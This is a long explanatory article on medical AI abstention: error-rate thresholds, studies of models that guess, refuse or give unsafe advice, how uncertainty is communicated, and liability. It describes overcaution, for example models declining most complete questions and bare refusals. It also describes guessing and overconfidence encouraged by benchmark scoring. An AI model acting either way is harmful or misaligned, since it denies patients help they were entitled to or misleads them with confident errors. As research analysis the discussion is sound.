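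A hospital that instead capped the average error rate at 5% would get a much worse result. The assistant could answer the 850 safest questions and about 46 of the questions with a 30% chance of error, because the safest questions keep the average down. If declining does no harm, each of those 46 answers does, on average, five times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The curve slopes only if the assistant's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant that was equally confident about all 1,000 questions, like Dr. Ames in the earlier example, would have to decline at random, and its error rate would be 9.1% no matter how many it answered.

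In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small model answered questions from the American medical licensing exam eight times each. On 746 questions all eight answers agreed from the start, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. Asking again can't reveal these errors, so the researchers checked whether the eight explanations supported each other, and then showed the model evidence for other options. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers under this challenge, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones, so most of the errors remained.

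With these signals, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of them wrong. Scaled to all 746 questions, this amounts to withholding about 270 right answers to avoid about 63 wrong ones. If declining does neither good nor harm, this tradeoff is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 4.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

Wang and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee that the average error rate among answered questions will very probably stay below a chosen limit, which was 15% in this test. But the error rate was already below that, at 13.4%, when the system answered every question. The system declined so many questions mainly because it had too few calibration questions (ones with known answers, used to set the cut-off) to guarantee the limit. With more calibration questions from the same source, it could answer about nine in ten. The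 guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. It covers only the average error rate, so it permits the kind of harmful answers that the 5% cap let through.

### A blank scores zero

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right still scores more on average by guessing. Such a test sets H and C in the rule to zero, which makes the tolerable chance of error 100%.

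Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models confabulate in large part because benchmarks reward guessing over admitting doubt. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. A model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits doubt, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

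Wrong answers come from the first stage of training as well as from grading. In that stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and some facts in it, of which birthdays are the standard example, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A rare side effect described in a single case report presumably poses the same problem. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but guessing earns a higher score on the tests.

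Their remedy is to state a confidence target in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs

penalty = t / (1 − t)

For a target of 95%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 19 points, which matches the example where H = 19B and declining does no harm. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks because they think a separate hallucination test won't change much while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing. They acknowledge that the penalty should ideally match the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm differs by use. A hospital testing an assistant for one task could set a penalty closer to the real harm.

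Telling a trained model about the stakes doesn't seem to be enough to make it abstain when it should. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the right answer from exam questions, added the option "I abstain", and presented the choice as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. Penalizing wrong answers during training might work better than describing the stakes in a prompt, but this study didn't test that.

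### Lists that contain the right answer nine times in ten

The probabilities a model assigns to each option can also indicate how uncertain its answer is. Conformal prediction uses them to produce a list of plausible answers. Researchers take questions with known answers, record the probability the model assigned to each correct answer, and choose a cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new question, the list includes every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.

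Suppose a model lists every diagnosis whose probability meets a 15% cut-off. If it gives pneumonia 70%, a lung clot 20%, heart failure 6% and a cracked rib 4%, the list contains pneumonia and the lung clot. A longer list means more doubt, so a hospital could let the assistant answer only when the list has one entry.

The list will include the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a poor model produces longer lists. Like the guarantee on average error, this one holds only on average, and only if new patients resemble the old ones. A method that lists the right diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients with common diseases and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones still meets the 90% guarantee. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research showing that uneven calibration can make abstention harmful for under-represented conditions, even when the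 overall figures look good.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used conformal prediction in a test called MedAbstain. They made versions of about 2,000 exam questions with and without an option to abstain, and with and without the most important clue, such as the one symptom that separates two diseases. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the models' lists of possible answers more than removing the clue did. Machcha and colleagues interpret this as greater uncertainty, but an extra option allows a longer list anyway. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini's average list grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase equal to the one option added.

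In their more informative human check, reviewers judged that a clinician should decline to answer 38 of 49 questions with a missing clue. The Qwen models checked declined only five of those 38, and two of the other 11. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The models may have declined so rarely partly because the instructions told them to select the correct answer.

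Abstaining more often isn't enough if a model declines complete questions almost as often as those missing key information. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B declined 56% of complete questions from a private question bank and 66% of questions with the key clue missing. Declining over half of the complete questions raised its accuracy on the rest only from 46% to 57%.

### None of the above

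In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of an abstention option affects how often models choose it. They gave 17 models questions from two medical exams and a series of real cases in JAMA, and replaced the right answer with an abstention option, so every other option was wrong. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose the abstention option about 50% of the time when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance".

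The researchers then offered the models both "None of the Above" and "I don't know". They considered it logical for an unsure model to move from the other choices to "I don't know", but only four of the 17 models did so. Some models chose more wrong answers when "I don't know" was available. On average, models chose "I don't know" for 5% of the JAMA cases and a wrong answer for 71%.

The count of four is tentative. GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers rose by three percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by two on one of the exams. With only 400 questions from each source, these shifts amount to about 12 and eight questions and could be due to chance. The very low use of "I don't know" is much firmer evidence. Guo and colleagues also found that as models got larger, they improved faster at choosing right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, a gap the paper calls the "humility deficit".

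Newer models have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on exam questions with no correct option and on 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. They repeated both tests with a "safety prompt" that told the model to abstain, ask or refer the patient when appropriate.

| Model | Answered with no right option | With safety prompt | Gave unsafe advice when provoked | With safety prompt |
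|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 91% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models at rejecting a list of wrong options and the best at resisting provocation. A buyer therefore can't assume a model that abstains well in one kind of test will abstain well in another.

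The safety prompt was worthwhile for most models. Excluding Grok 3, the models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on questions that had a right answer. Grok 3 improved most on the unanswerable questions but lost more accuracy on the answerable ones.

Removing the right answer from an exam question is an artificial test, because patients don't come with a list of answers to choose from. A model might identify the correct diagnosis but choose the closest option when it isn't listed, because exam questions normally have a right answer. The researchers' test with 861 realistic health conversations is closer to practice. Models answered when they should have asked a question, declined or referred the patient in 21% to 45% of cases, according to the AI judges that graded them. This error occurred in 5% to 36% of conversations with signs of an emergency, compared with 73% to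 96% of those that lacked detail but seemed harmless.

Some of those last failures are debatable. When a patient mentioned recurrent hand tremors and little else, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before suggesting follow-up care. This response got a very low score, but a list of causes might well help the patient decide what to tell her doctor.

### Doubt that doesn't grow with difficulty

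A model can use its own confidence to decide when to abstain only if that confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Physicians' confidence barely fell on the hard cases in Meyer's experiment, and models seem to have a similar weakness. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every general-purpose model tested on questions about medical images was overconfident, and that larger models were no better. Overconfidence was greater on open-ended questions than on those with fixed choices, so an assistant that writes free text is probably less well calibrated than its exam results suggest.

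A single measure of calibration can hide large differences between specialties. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of a model's uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. If a hospital sets one confidence cut-off for every department, the assistant could answer too often in some departments and decline too often in others. In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange described models giving a patient unlike any in their training data the same confidence score as a textbook case.

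*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) offers the most direct comparison between physicians and models. Both graded written answers to clinical questions and could abstain. The physicians were told to abstain when they lacked the expertise, and they did so more often as the questions got harder. The two models whose grades agreed best with the physicians' never abstained. Grading is a different task from diagnosis, but a hospital using either model would get no signal about which grades to check.

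### Asking for one more fact

A doctor who isn't sure can ask another question instead of declining to answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three recent models on 50 invented patients, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available facts, for a total of 200 situations. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. At least two models chose differently in 137 of these situations. When given every available fact, Qwen 3.8 still asked for another half the time, though it couldn't have known that none were left. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in 6% of these cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. Yang and Wu had turned off GPT's extra reasoning, so it may normally behave differently.

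For Qwen, they also compared these three choices with a simpler choice between diagnosing and abstaining. The extra options removed 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but also 43 of its 105 right ones. Some other cases changed in the opposite direction, so the net result was two fewer wrong diagnoses and 27 fewer right ones. If declining does neither harm nor good, the trade is worthwhile only when a wrong diagnosis does at least 13.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. The reduction of two wrong diagnoses could also easily be due to chance.

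When Qwen selected which fact to receive, it made a diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 57% when the fact was chosen at random. Its diagnoses were correct 65% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. The difference in how often it made a diagnosis was borderline, but the pattern resembles Oskamp's experiment, in which extra reading raised confidence but not accuracy.

In a real consultation, more facts emerge whether or not the assistant asks. *DoC* (2026) studies a model that listens to a clinician talking with a patient and repeatedly decides whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait. The break-even rule still applies, but C changes from minute to minute, because waiting for the next sentence does almost no harm, while waiting for tomorrow's appointment may do a great deal.

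### Where the declined questions go

A declined question doesn't disappear. If the patient will get an answer from another source that is wrong with probability q, declining is worth (1 − q)B − qH, minus the cost D of any delay. Comparing that with the assistant's own answer gives

e ≤ q + D / (B + H)

If the source a person would otherwise use can answer without delay, the assistant should answer whenever it is less likely than that source to be wrong. If that source is an experienced specialist who is wrong 2% of the time, the assistant should answer only when its chance of error is below 2%. If it is a forum that is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 20%. If the assistant declined the 150 questions in the earlier table that have a 10% chance of error, and everyone who asked them went to that forum, they would get 30 wrong answers instead of 15.

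An assistant for the public therefore shouldn't automatically decline more often than one for clinicians, even though patients are worse at catching its errors. "See your doctor" is sound advice for someone who can get an appointment, but some people turn to a chatbot because they can't. On Microsoft's very hard cases, the AI was also right far more often than generalists working alone, so referring such a case to one of them could make an error more likely. None of the abstention studies tracked where people went after a refusal, so q usually has to be guessed.

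An assistant that abstains too readily creates different problems. Yang and Wu note that unnecessary deferrals could delay care and add to clinicians' workload. Such deferrals could also lead clinicians to ignore warnings, as many already do with drug-interaction alerts that turn out not to matter.

For the same 1,000 questions, the assistant could instead show every answer and attach a warning to the risky ones. If it warns about everything with at least a 10% chance of error, the clinician sees 300 warnings, and one in four of those answers is wrong. If it also warns about answers with a 4% chance of error, she sees 600 warnings, and about one in seven of those answers is wrong. The extra warnings make her decisions safer if she reads them all carefully, because the number of wrong answers without a warning falls from 16 to four. But if she reads all 300 warnings carefully and only half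 of the 600, the number of wrong answers that nobody examines rises from 16 to about 48.

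## How to tell patients and clinicians that an answer is uncertain

An assistant that declines a question, or gives an answer that may well be wrong, needs a way to tell the person who asked. Doctors face the same problem, and research on how patients react to a doctor's doubt is much older than the equivalent research on AI.

### Two videos of the same consultation

Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the British public two videos, in random order, of a doctor explaining test results. About half the participants watched consultations about a headache, and the rest watched consultations about a change in bowel habit. In one video the doctor discussed other possible diagnoses and how sure the doctors were, while in the other the doctor never acknowledged any doubt. Participants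 rated each consultation from 0 to 10 on several points and then chose the one they preferred.

The more uncertain doctor won 71 of 111 votes (64%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 73%). That doctor's video raised worry by 1.14 points. Trust in the doctor rose by 0.17 points (99% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.65). This rise could easily be chance, but a large loss of trust is unlikely, at least in this group.

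People who preferred the uncertain doctor mostly said they wanted to be better informed. Some found it reassuring that the doctor had considered cancer, while others found the word frightening. A few said they preferred the video even though it had worried them more.

About three-quarters of the participants had a degree and two-thirds were 50 or older, but neither education nor scores on a questionnaire about tolerating uncertainty predicted which video they chose. A bigger limitation is that they were watching somebody else's consultation. The uncertain doctor also gave more information, so some people may have chosen that video for the information rather than the doubt.

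### "Not sure" and "let's see what happens"

Some earlier studies seem to contradict this result. Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, had 71 American parents read about a doctor assessing a child who had had stomach pain for three weeks. Each parent read one of three versions, in which the doctor said she was not sure of the diagnosis, listed several possible diagnoses, or named the most likely one. Parents who read the "not sure" version thought the doctor less competent, trusted her less and were less inclined to follow her instructions. Parents responded about equally well to the other two versions.

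A British study by Ogden and colleagues in 2002 asked 66 GPs and 550 patients how 14 expressions of uncertainty would affect a patient's confidence. According to *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021), spoken phrases such as "Let's see what happens" seemed to damage confidence most, and patients disliked them more than the GPs expected. Looking something up in a book or on a computer seemed harmless or even helpful. Patients who had known their GP for less time reacted worse.

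Two American studies included in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022), a review of 19 studies, were more favourable to doctors admitting uncertainty. Gordon and colleagues examined consultations between 43 doctors and 43 patients, all men, at a veterans' clinic in Oregon. Patients were more satisfied when doctors admitted uncertainty, but only if the doctors also gave information, spoke positively and treated the patient as a partner. Epstein and colleagues recorded 100 doctors with actors posing as patients, and surveyed 4,746 patients. Doctors who said things like "I don't know" did not get lower ratings.

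These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Bhise's experiment compared three ways of expressing doubt, while Cox's videos compared expressing doubt with not mentioning it. Patients can want to hear about doubt and still dislike a bare "I'm not sure". Dahm and colleagues found that explicit admissions of doubt always took the form of a negative statement, such as "I don't know", which gives the patient no information about the illness. The uncertain doctor in Cox's video also said what the doubt was about.

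The settings and methods differed too. The parents in Bhise's study were judging a stranger who was treating a child, while the patients in Gordon's were older men with chronic illnesses. Ogden's participants had to guess how they would react. Gordon's study was observational, so it can't rule out that doctors who admit doubt are also better listeners. Epstein's ratings came from surveyed patients, not the actors, so many raters may never have heard the doctor say "I don't know".

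Dahm and colleagues point out that patients may not recognize indirect wording as doubt. If a parent hears "most likely a virus" and remembers only "a virus", her trust stays high because she missed the doubt. Some reactions also reflect prejudice. In a Swiss study in the review, doubt lowered satisfaction only when a female doctor expressed it to a male patient.

### Whether to worry the patient

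Many doctors don't mention their doubts because they want to spare patients worry. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, asked 36 British hospital doctors to explain four uncertain diagnoses as they would to a typical patient. The doctors rarely said outright that the diagnosis might be wrong. In one case, a normal brain scan made a bleed very unlikely but not impossible, yet one doctor said the scan had ruled it out.

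*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) argues that avoiding worry is usually a poor reason for withholding information from patients. On its account of harm, something harms a person only if she would have been better off without it. Worry that makes a patient watch for warning signs and come back in time can leave her better off, so it need not be a harm. Worry is harmful when it is out of proportion to the risk, disrupts her life, or has a cause she can do nothing about. Even then, telling her may do more good than harm, because she understands her situation, can make her own decisions and has more reason to trust doctors. Saying nothing can also cause worry, since patients may guess what a test is for and imagine something worse than the truth.

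The first step of this argument applies to only a few patients, because most working diagnoses are right. A patient who turns out to have a strained muscle might well have been happier if nobody had mentioned her heart. Cox and Fritz reply that doctors can't know this beforehand and have to go by the consequences they can reasonably expect. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 patients home, four of them with a dangerous illness, and frank explanations bring one more of the four back in time. Most people would probably accept 1,000 slightly more worried patients and some needless visits in return. If the explanations bring nobody back, the remaining reason to give them is that patients want to know, and about a third of Cox's participants did not.

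The most serious objections concern particular patients. British guidance lets doctors withhold information in exceptional cases where it would cause serious harm, which means more than upsetting the patient. A long list of diagnoses can also leave a confused patient less able to make decisions. Disclosure may also harm other patients. One participant in the video study said that the mention of cancer would make them push for tests they probably didn't need.

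Asking patients how much they want to know may not be enough, because few would think to ask whether a normal scan can miss a bleed. Doctors who guess from a patient's background may guess unfairly, and studies have found that black patients receive less information than white ones. Cox and colleagues therefore recommend telling patients more by default. This seems right when the patient can act on the information. When she can't, a brief statement of doubt and an offer to explain further would let her choose how much to hear. An assistant could do this more easily than a GP, who has other patients waiting.

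### Telling people when to come back

Safety-netting means telling a patient which changes should bring them back, and how soon. It works badly if the patient thinks the diagnosis is settled. In a study of 27 people whose cancer was found after an emergency visit, some had kept believing an earlier, harmless diagnosis. British GPs in another study agreed that they should explain when a diagnosis is provisional, but said that short appointments and patients who wanted "black and white answers" made this difficult.

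There is little evidence that admitting doubt makes patients more likely to return. In the video study, the stated likelihood of returning rose by 0.31 points, which was not significant. However, most people had already said they would be very likely to return. Saying this in a questionnaire is also easier than going back to a crowded emergency department at night.

A proper trial would have to be very large. Suppose half of the patients sent home with a dangerous illness now return in time, and better advice would raise this to three-quarters. Researchers would need about 55 such patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 0.4% of the patients sent home have a dangerous illness, each group would need nearly 14,000 patients.

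*Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* notes that false reassurance can delay a diagnosis, while unreassuring messages can cause needless anxiety. In *Doctor, please tell me it’s nothing serious*, patients who feared a serious disease felt better when the GP explained why the complaint wasn't serious and what harmless cause it had. Those who feared lasting consequences felt better when they believed they could influence the problem. A good message can therefore combine a reason for optimism with something the patient can do.

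### Assistants that express doubt

In the best-known experiment on expressing uncertainty in AI medical answers, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and all could use other sources. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but…". The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

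| What participants saw | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people answered more accurately, and the rate at which they agreed with it fell from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal wording had weaker effects that could be due to chance. But even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people followed more than half of its wrong answers, and the group without AI did best.

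The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so the AI's doubt was unrelated to whether it was right. Expressing doubt probably worked as well as it did because half of the answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, doubt lowered participants' accuracy by three to four percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about eight when the AI was wrong. On those rough figures, doubt helps only if more than about 25% to 30% of the doubtful answers are wrong. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, random doubt would lower accuracy by about two points. An assistant should therefore save "I'm not sure" for answers that are much more likely than usual to be wrong.

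First-person doubt also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, although they thought it about as trustworthy as before. The impersonal wording did not have this effect. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to choose the impersonal wording, even though it protects users less.

Small differences in phrasing can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". The figure was only 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", though most people would struggle to explain how that differs from "fairly sure". An assistant that varies its phrases for style could change how people act even when its confidence hasn't changed.

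General warnings work differently because they apply to right and wrong answers alike. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of AI, in an experiment with 500 people. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained how language models produce errors. Everyone then looked at the same sample conversations about health.

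The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so roughly two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted AI more than the average person who saw the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Only people who knew more about AI gained confidence, and those who knew less lost more trust. Every group saw either the disclaimer or the cards, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer had any effect.

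A cautious answer can also fail because it seems to offer nothing. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India expected medical advice to end in a treatment, and one called a cautious chatbot "too passive". Some saw no value in a consultation without a prescription. A chatbot's manner can also affect whether people accept its wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with Indian community health workers on questions without a clear answer. The workers accepted 61.7% of the wrong answers from one style of chatbot, but only 7.1% from a version that spoke as the health department in a more distant tone. They still followed 88.9% of that version's correct answers.

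### "The model defers to you"

Clinicians can draw the wrong conclusion when an AI assistant gives no answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each disease has its own treatment. The clinicians first worked without AI. In later cases, half saw all of the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. For the other half, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

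| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level. But clinicians still missed 42 of every 100 needed treatments, 11 more than without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not a prediction that the disease was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read deferrals that way anyway, or that the diseases the AI made predictions about came to mind more easily. Clinicians who had never used such tools at work missed 13 percentage points more of the needed treatments with AI than without it, compared with two points more for experienced users, though the study was not designed to compare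 those groups.

The rule for when an assistant should leave a question to a clinician must account for her error rate after she has seen the deferral message, which may be higher than her usual one. Overall accuracy with the message was seven points lower than without AI, though this drop was not statistically significant. There was also a statistically significant rise in missed treatments.

Showing a confidence score instead of hiding the answer has had mixed results. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested this in breast cancer care with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the score was low, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer, but their performance did not change significantly. When the score was high, they did slightly worse, perhaps because they relied on the AI too much.

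A model's confidence score may also be wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI and brain scans, cites audits in which models' stated confidence in wrong answers averaged 82% to 97%. A doctor who saw "90% confident" beside such an answer would be worse informed than one who saw no number. A hospital should display scores only after checking them against known diagnoses in its own patients.

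### What carries over from doctors

Trust in an answer should match how likely it is to be right, so a loss of trust can be good or bad. Research on doctors usually treats it as a drawback of admitting doubt, while research on AI often treats it as a success. The experiments on doctors described here didn't vary whether the doctor was right, so they can't show whether patients' trust moved in the right direction.

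| Finding about doctors | Evidence about AI assistants |
|---|---|
| A bare "not sure" lowers trust, as Bhise and colleagues found | Partly similar: Kim and colleagues found that first-person doubt made people less willing to use the system |
| Listing possible diagnoses does less damage than "not sure" | Apparently untested |
| Most people prefer a doctor who expresses doubt, as Cox and colleagues found | Apparently untested for the same consultation with and without doubt |
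| Patients dislike "Let's see what happens" | Similar: people in urban India wanted advice to end in a treatment |
| Open doubt goes down better with information and partnership | Apparently untested |
| Admitting doubt may bring patients back in time | Unproven for doctors and apparently untested for AI |

Some findings about doctors may not apply to AI. Patients who knew their GP well were more tolerant of doubt, but an AI assistant is often more like a stranger. Patients also respond to a doctor's eye contact and hesitation, which a written message lacks. But people can reread a message or show it to a relative, whereas participants in Cox's study couldn't pause the video.

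### Three ways to decline one question

One of the cases that Cox, Hatfield and Fritz gave to doctors works well as an example. A 45-year-old man who normally cycles ten miles a day had chest pain for half an hour after mild exertion. The hospital found nothing wrong on a chest X-ray, a heart tracing and blood tests, and sent him home without a follow-up appointment. Suppose he feels well the next day and asks an assistant what caused the pain and whether he can go cycling. The assistant's confidence is too low for it to answer. It could decline in any of these ways:

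- Bare refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't answer that question."
- Generic disclaimer: "Chest pain has many possible causes. I'm an AI and can make mistakes. This isn't medical advice, so please consult a healthcare professional."
- Specific statement: "I can't tell what caused your pain. Your normal tests make a heart attack or a blood clot in the lungs very unlikely. Acid reflux or a strained muscle could explain it. There is also a small chance that it was angina, which happens when the heart gets too little blood, and your tests don't rule that out. Please ring your GP today, say that the pain came on with exertion, and ask when you can cycle again. Avoid hard exercise until then. Call an ambulance if the pain comes back and doesn't go away within a few minutes of rest, or if you also feel breathless, sweaty or faint."

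The bare refusal contains nothing false, but it leaves him not knowing whether to get on his bicycle. He might also conclude that the question was too trivial to answer, or the answer too alarming.

The disclaimer says to see a professional, but the patient saw several yesterday. It doesn't say why he should see another, or how soon. The same words would suit a question about a sore toe, so he learns nothing from them about his own risk. If they appear under every answer, he will probably stop reading them.

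The specific statement covers what is unknown, what remains possible, what to do next and when to seek help. It opens with first-person doubt, the wording that worked better in Kim's experiment. It then explains why the worst causes are unlikely, as the reassuring GPs did, and avoids passive wording such as "Let's see what happens". If the patient still had chest pain while typing, the advice to call an ambulance should come first.

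This version may frighten him by mentioning angina, and if the assistant gives similar advice to everyone with normal tests, GPs will get many more calls. An assistant that is too uncertain to name the cause might also make up possible causes or leave out a warning sign. A hospital could reduce that risk by having clinicians write the advice for common symptoms in advance, so that the assistant only has to choose the right text. No experiment described here has compared these three versions, so the evidence for the third comes from separate findings about its parts.

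That comparison would be fairly easy to make. If 60% of patients followed the advice in the disclaimer and 70% followed that in the specific statement, a trial with about 360 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would show whether patients follow the advice, but not whether the message prevents heart attacks.

### The same message for his doctor

If the man's GP asked the assistant about him, she wouldn't need a definition of angina or instructions to call an ambulance. She would need to know exactly which question the assistant had left open, and that its silence was not reassurance. Her version might read:

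"The cause of the chest pain has not been determined. Normal troponins, ECG, D-dimer and chest X-ray make a heart attack, lung clot or collapsed lung unlikely. This tool has not assessed him for angina. These results do not exclude it, and this is not a negative finding. The pain began with exertion, which makes angina more likely, but he regularly cycles ten miles without pain and has few risk factors, which make it less likely. The record does not show whether the pain has returned, and it contains no exercise test or scan of the heart's arteries. He should be assessed for angina as he would be without this tool."

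The sentence about a negative finding addresses the mistake that the clinicians in Jabbour's study may have made. The GP can check the facts for and against angina with the patient, but she couldn't check a confidence score. The list of missing information helps her decide what to ask or order next. The message leaves out a best guess because one might bias her judgement.

The clinician should also see what the assistant told her patient. If he rings to ask when he can cycle again and doesn't mention that his pain came on with exertion, the receptionist may book him a routine appointment in three weeks.

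Clinicians in Jabbour's study had to confirm once, before they saw any AI output, that a deferral was not a negative finding. Repeating this beside each deferred diagnosis might work better, or clinicians might learn to skip it. Researchers could find out by rerunning the experiment with the reminder added and counting how many needed treatments clinicians still miss.

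## Who is responsible for the errors that remain

Even a well-worded message won't stop every wrong answer from reaching a patient. A tolerable error rate limits how many people get hurt, but it doesn't settle who is to blame for each injury, who pays for it and who must prevent the next one. Courts deal mainly with payment, and the party that pays is often not the one that could prevent another injury.

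### Ten milligrams a day

People with rheumatoid arthritis usually take methotrexate once a week. The same dose taken every day can shut down the bone marrow and kill them. Suppose a hospital doctor has an AI assistant draft a woman's discharge prescriptions. The assistant writes "methotrexate 10 mg once daily" and cites a guideline that actually recommends a weekly dose. The doctor signs without opening the guideline, the pharmacist dispenses the tablets, and two weeks later the woman is in intensive care.

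Moral responsibility depends on what people knew and what they could control. The doctor is to blame for signing the draft without reading it, though less so if her hospital allows her only two minutes per discharge. A colleague who did the same is equally to blame, even if that draft happened to be correct. The developer's share depends largely on whether it already knew that the assistant made this mistake.

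Legal liability is the duty to compensate the patient. The colleague has no such duty, because nobody got hurt. The hospital may owe a great deal even if its managers did nothing wrong, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence.

Whoever can prevent an error from recurring has the duty to do so. If doctors ask this assistant for 2,000 methotrexate prescriptions a month and it makes the same error in 1% of them, it will make 20 more next month, mostly in hospitals where no one knows about this patient. Only the developer can correct the assistant for all of these hospitals, so the developer has that duty even if a court decides that the doctor alone must pay damages.

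### Negligence and the two-minute check

To win a negligence case, the woman has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in that position, and injured her as a result. Courts compare a doctor with a competent colleague. Most competent doctors know that methotrexate is taken weekly for arthritis, or would look it up, so the prescriber would probably lose, and relying on an AI's advice would be no better a defence than relying on a medical student's.

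The pharmacist should have noticed too. The hospital itself may have been careless if it never set its prescribing software to block daily methotrexate. The woman could also sue the developer for negligence, but a wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness. She would have to show, for example, that the developer skipped a reasonable test or ignored earlier reports.

American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a calculation, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

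cost of the precaution < chance of the injury it would prevent × cost of that injury

Suppose the assistant gets 1% of doses wrong, and 5% of those errors cause a serious injury costing $1 million. A two-minute check costs $10 and catches 60% of the errors. The check then prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $300 of injury per prescription, so skipping it is clearly negligent. If the assistant gets fewer than one in 3,000 doses wrong, the check costs more than it saves, and a doctor who skips it has arguably done nothing wrong.

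In malpractice cases, courts usually rely on what competent doctors do instead of on Hand's formula. That standard can change, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that it may come to include AI. A doctor could then be negligent for not consulting an AI assistant, as well as for believing one.

Under negligence law, a patient harmed by an error gets nothing if the developer tested the system carefully and the doctor checked its output carefully, because nobody was at fault. As a hospital gets better at keeping errors to a tolerable rate, a larger share of the patients who are still harmed will be in this position.

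### Was the assistant defective?

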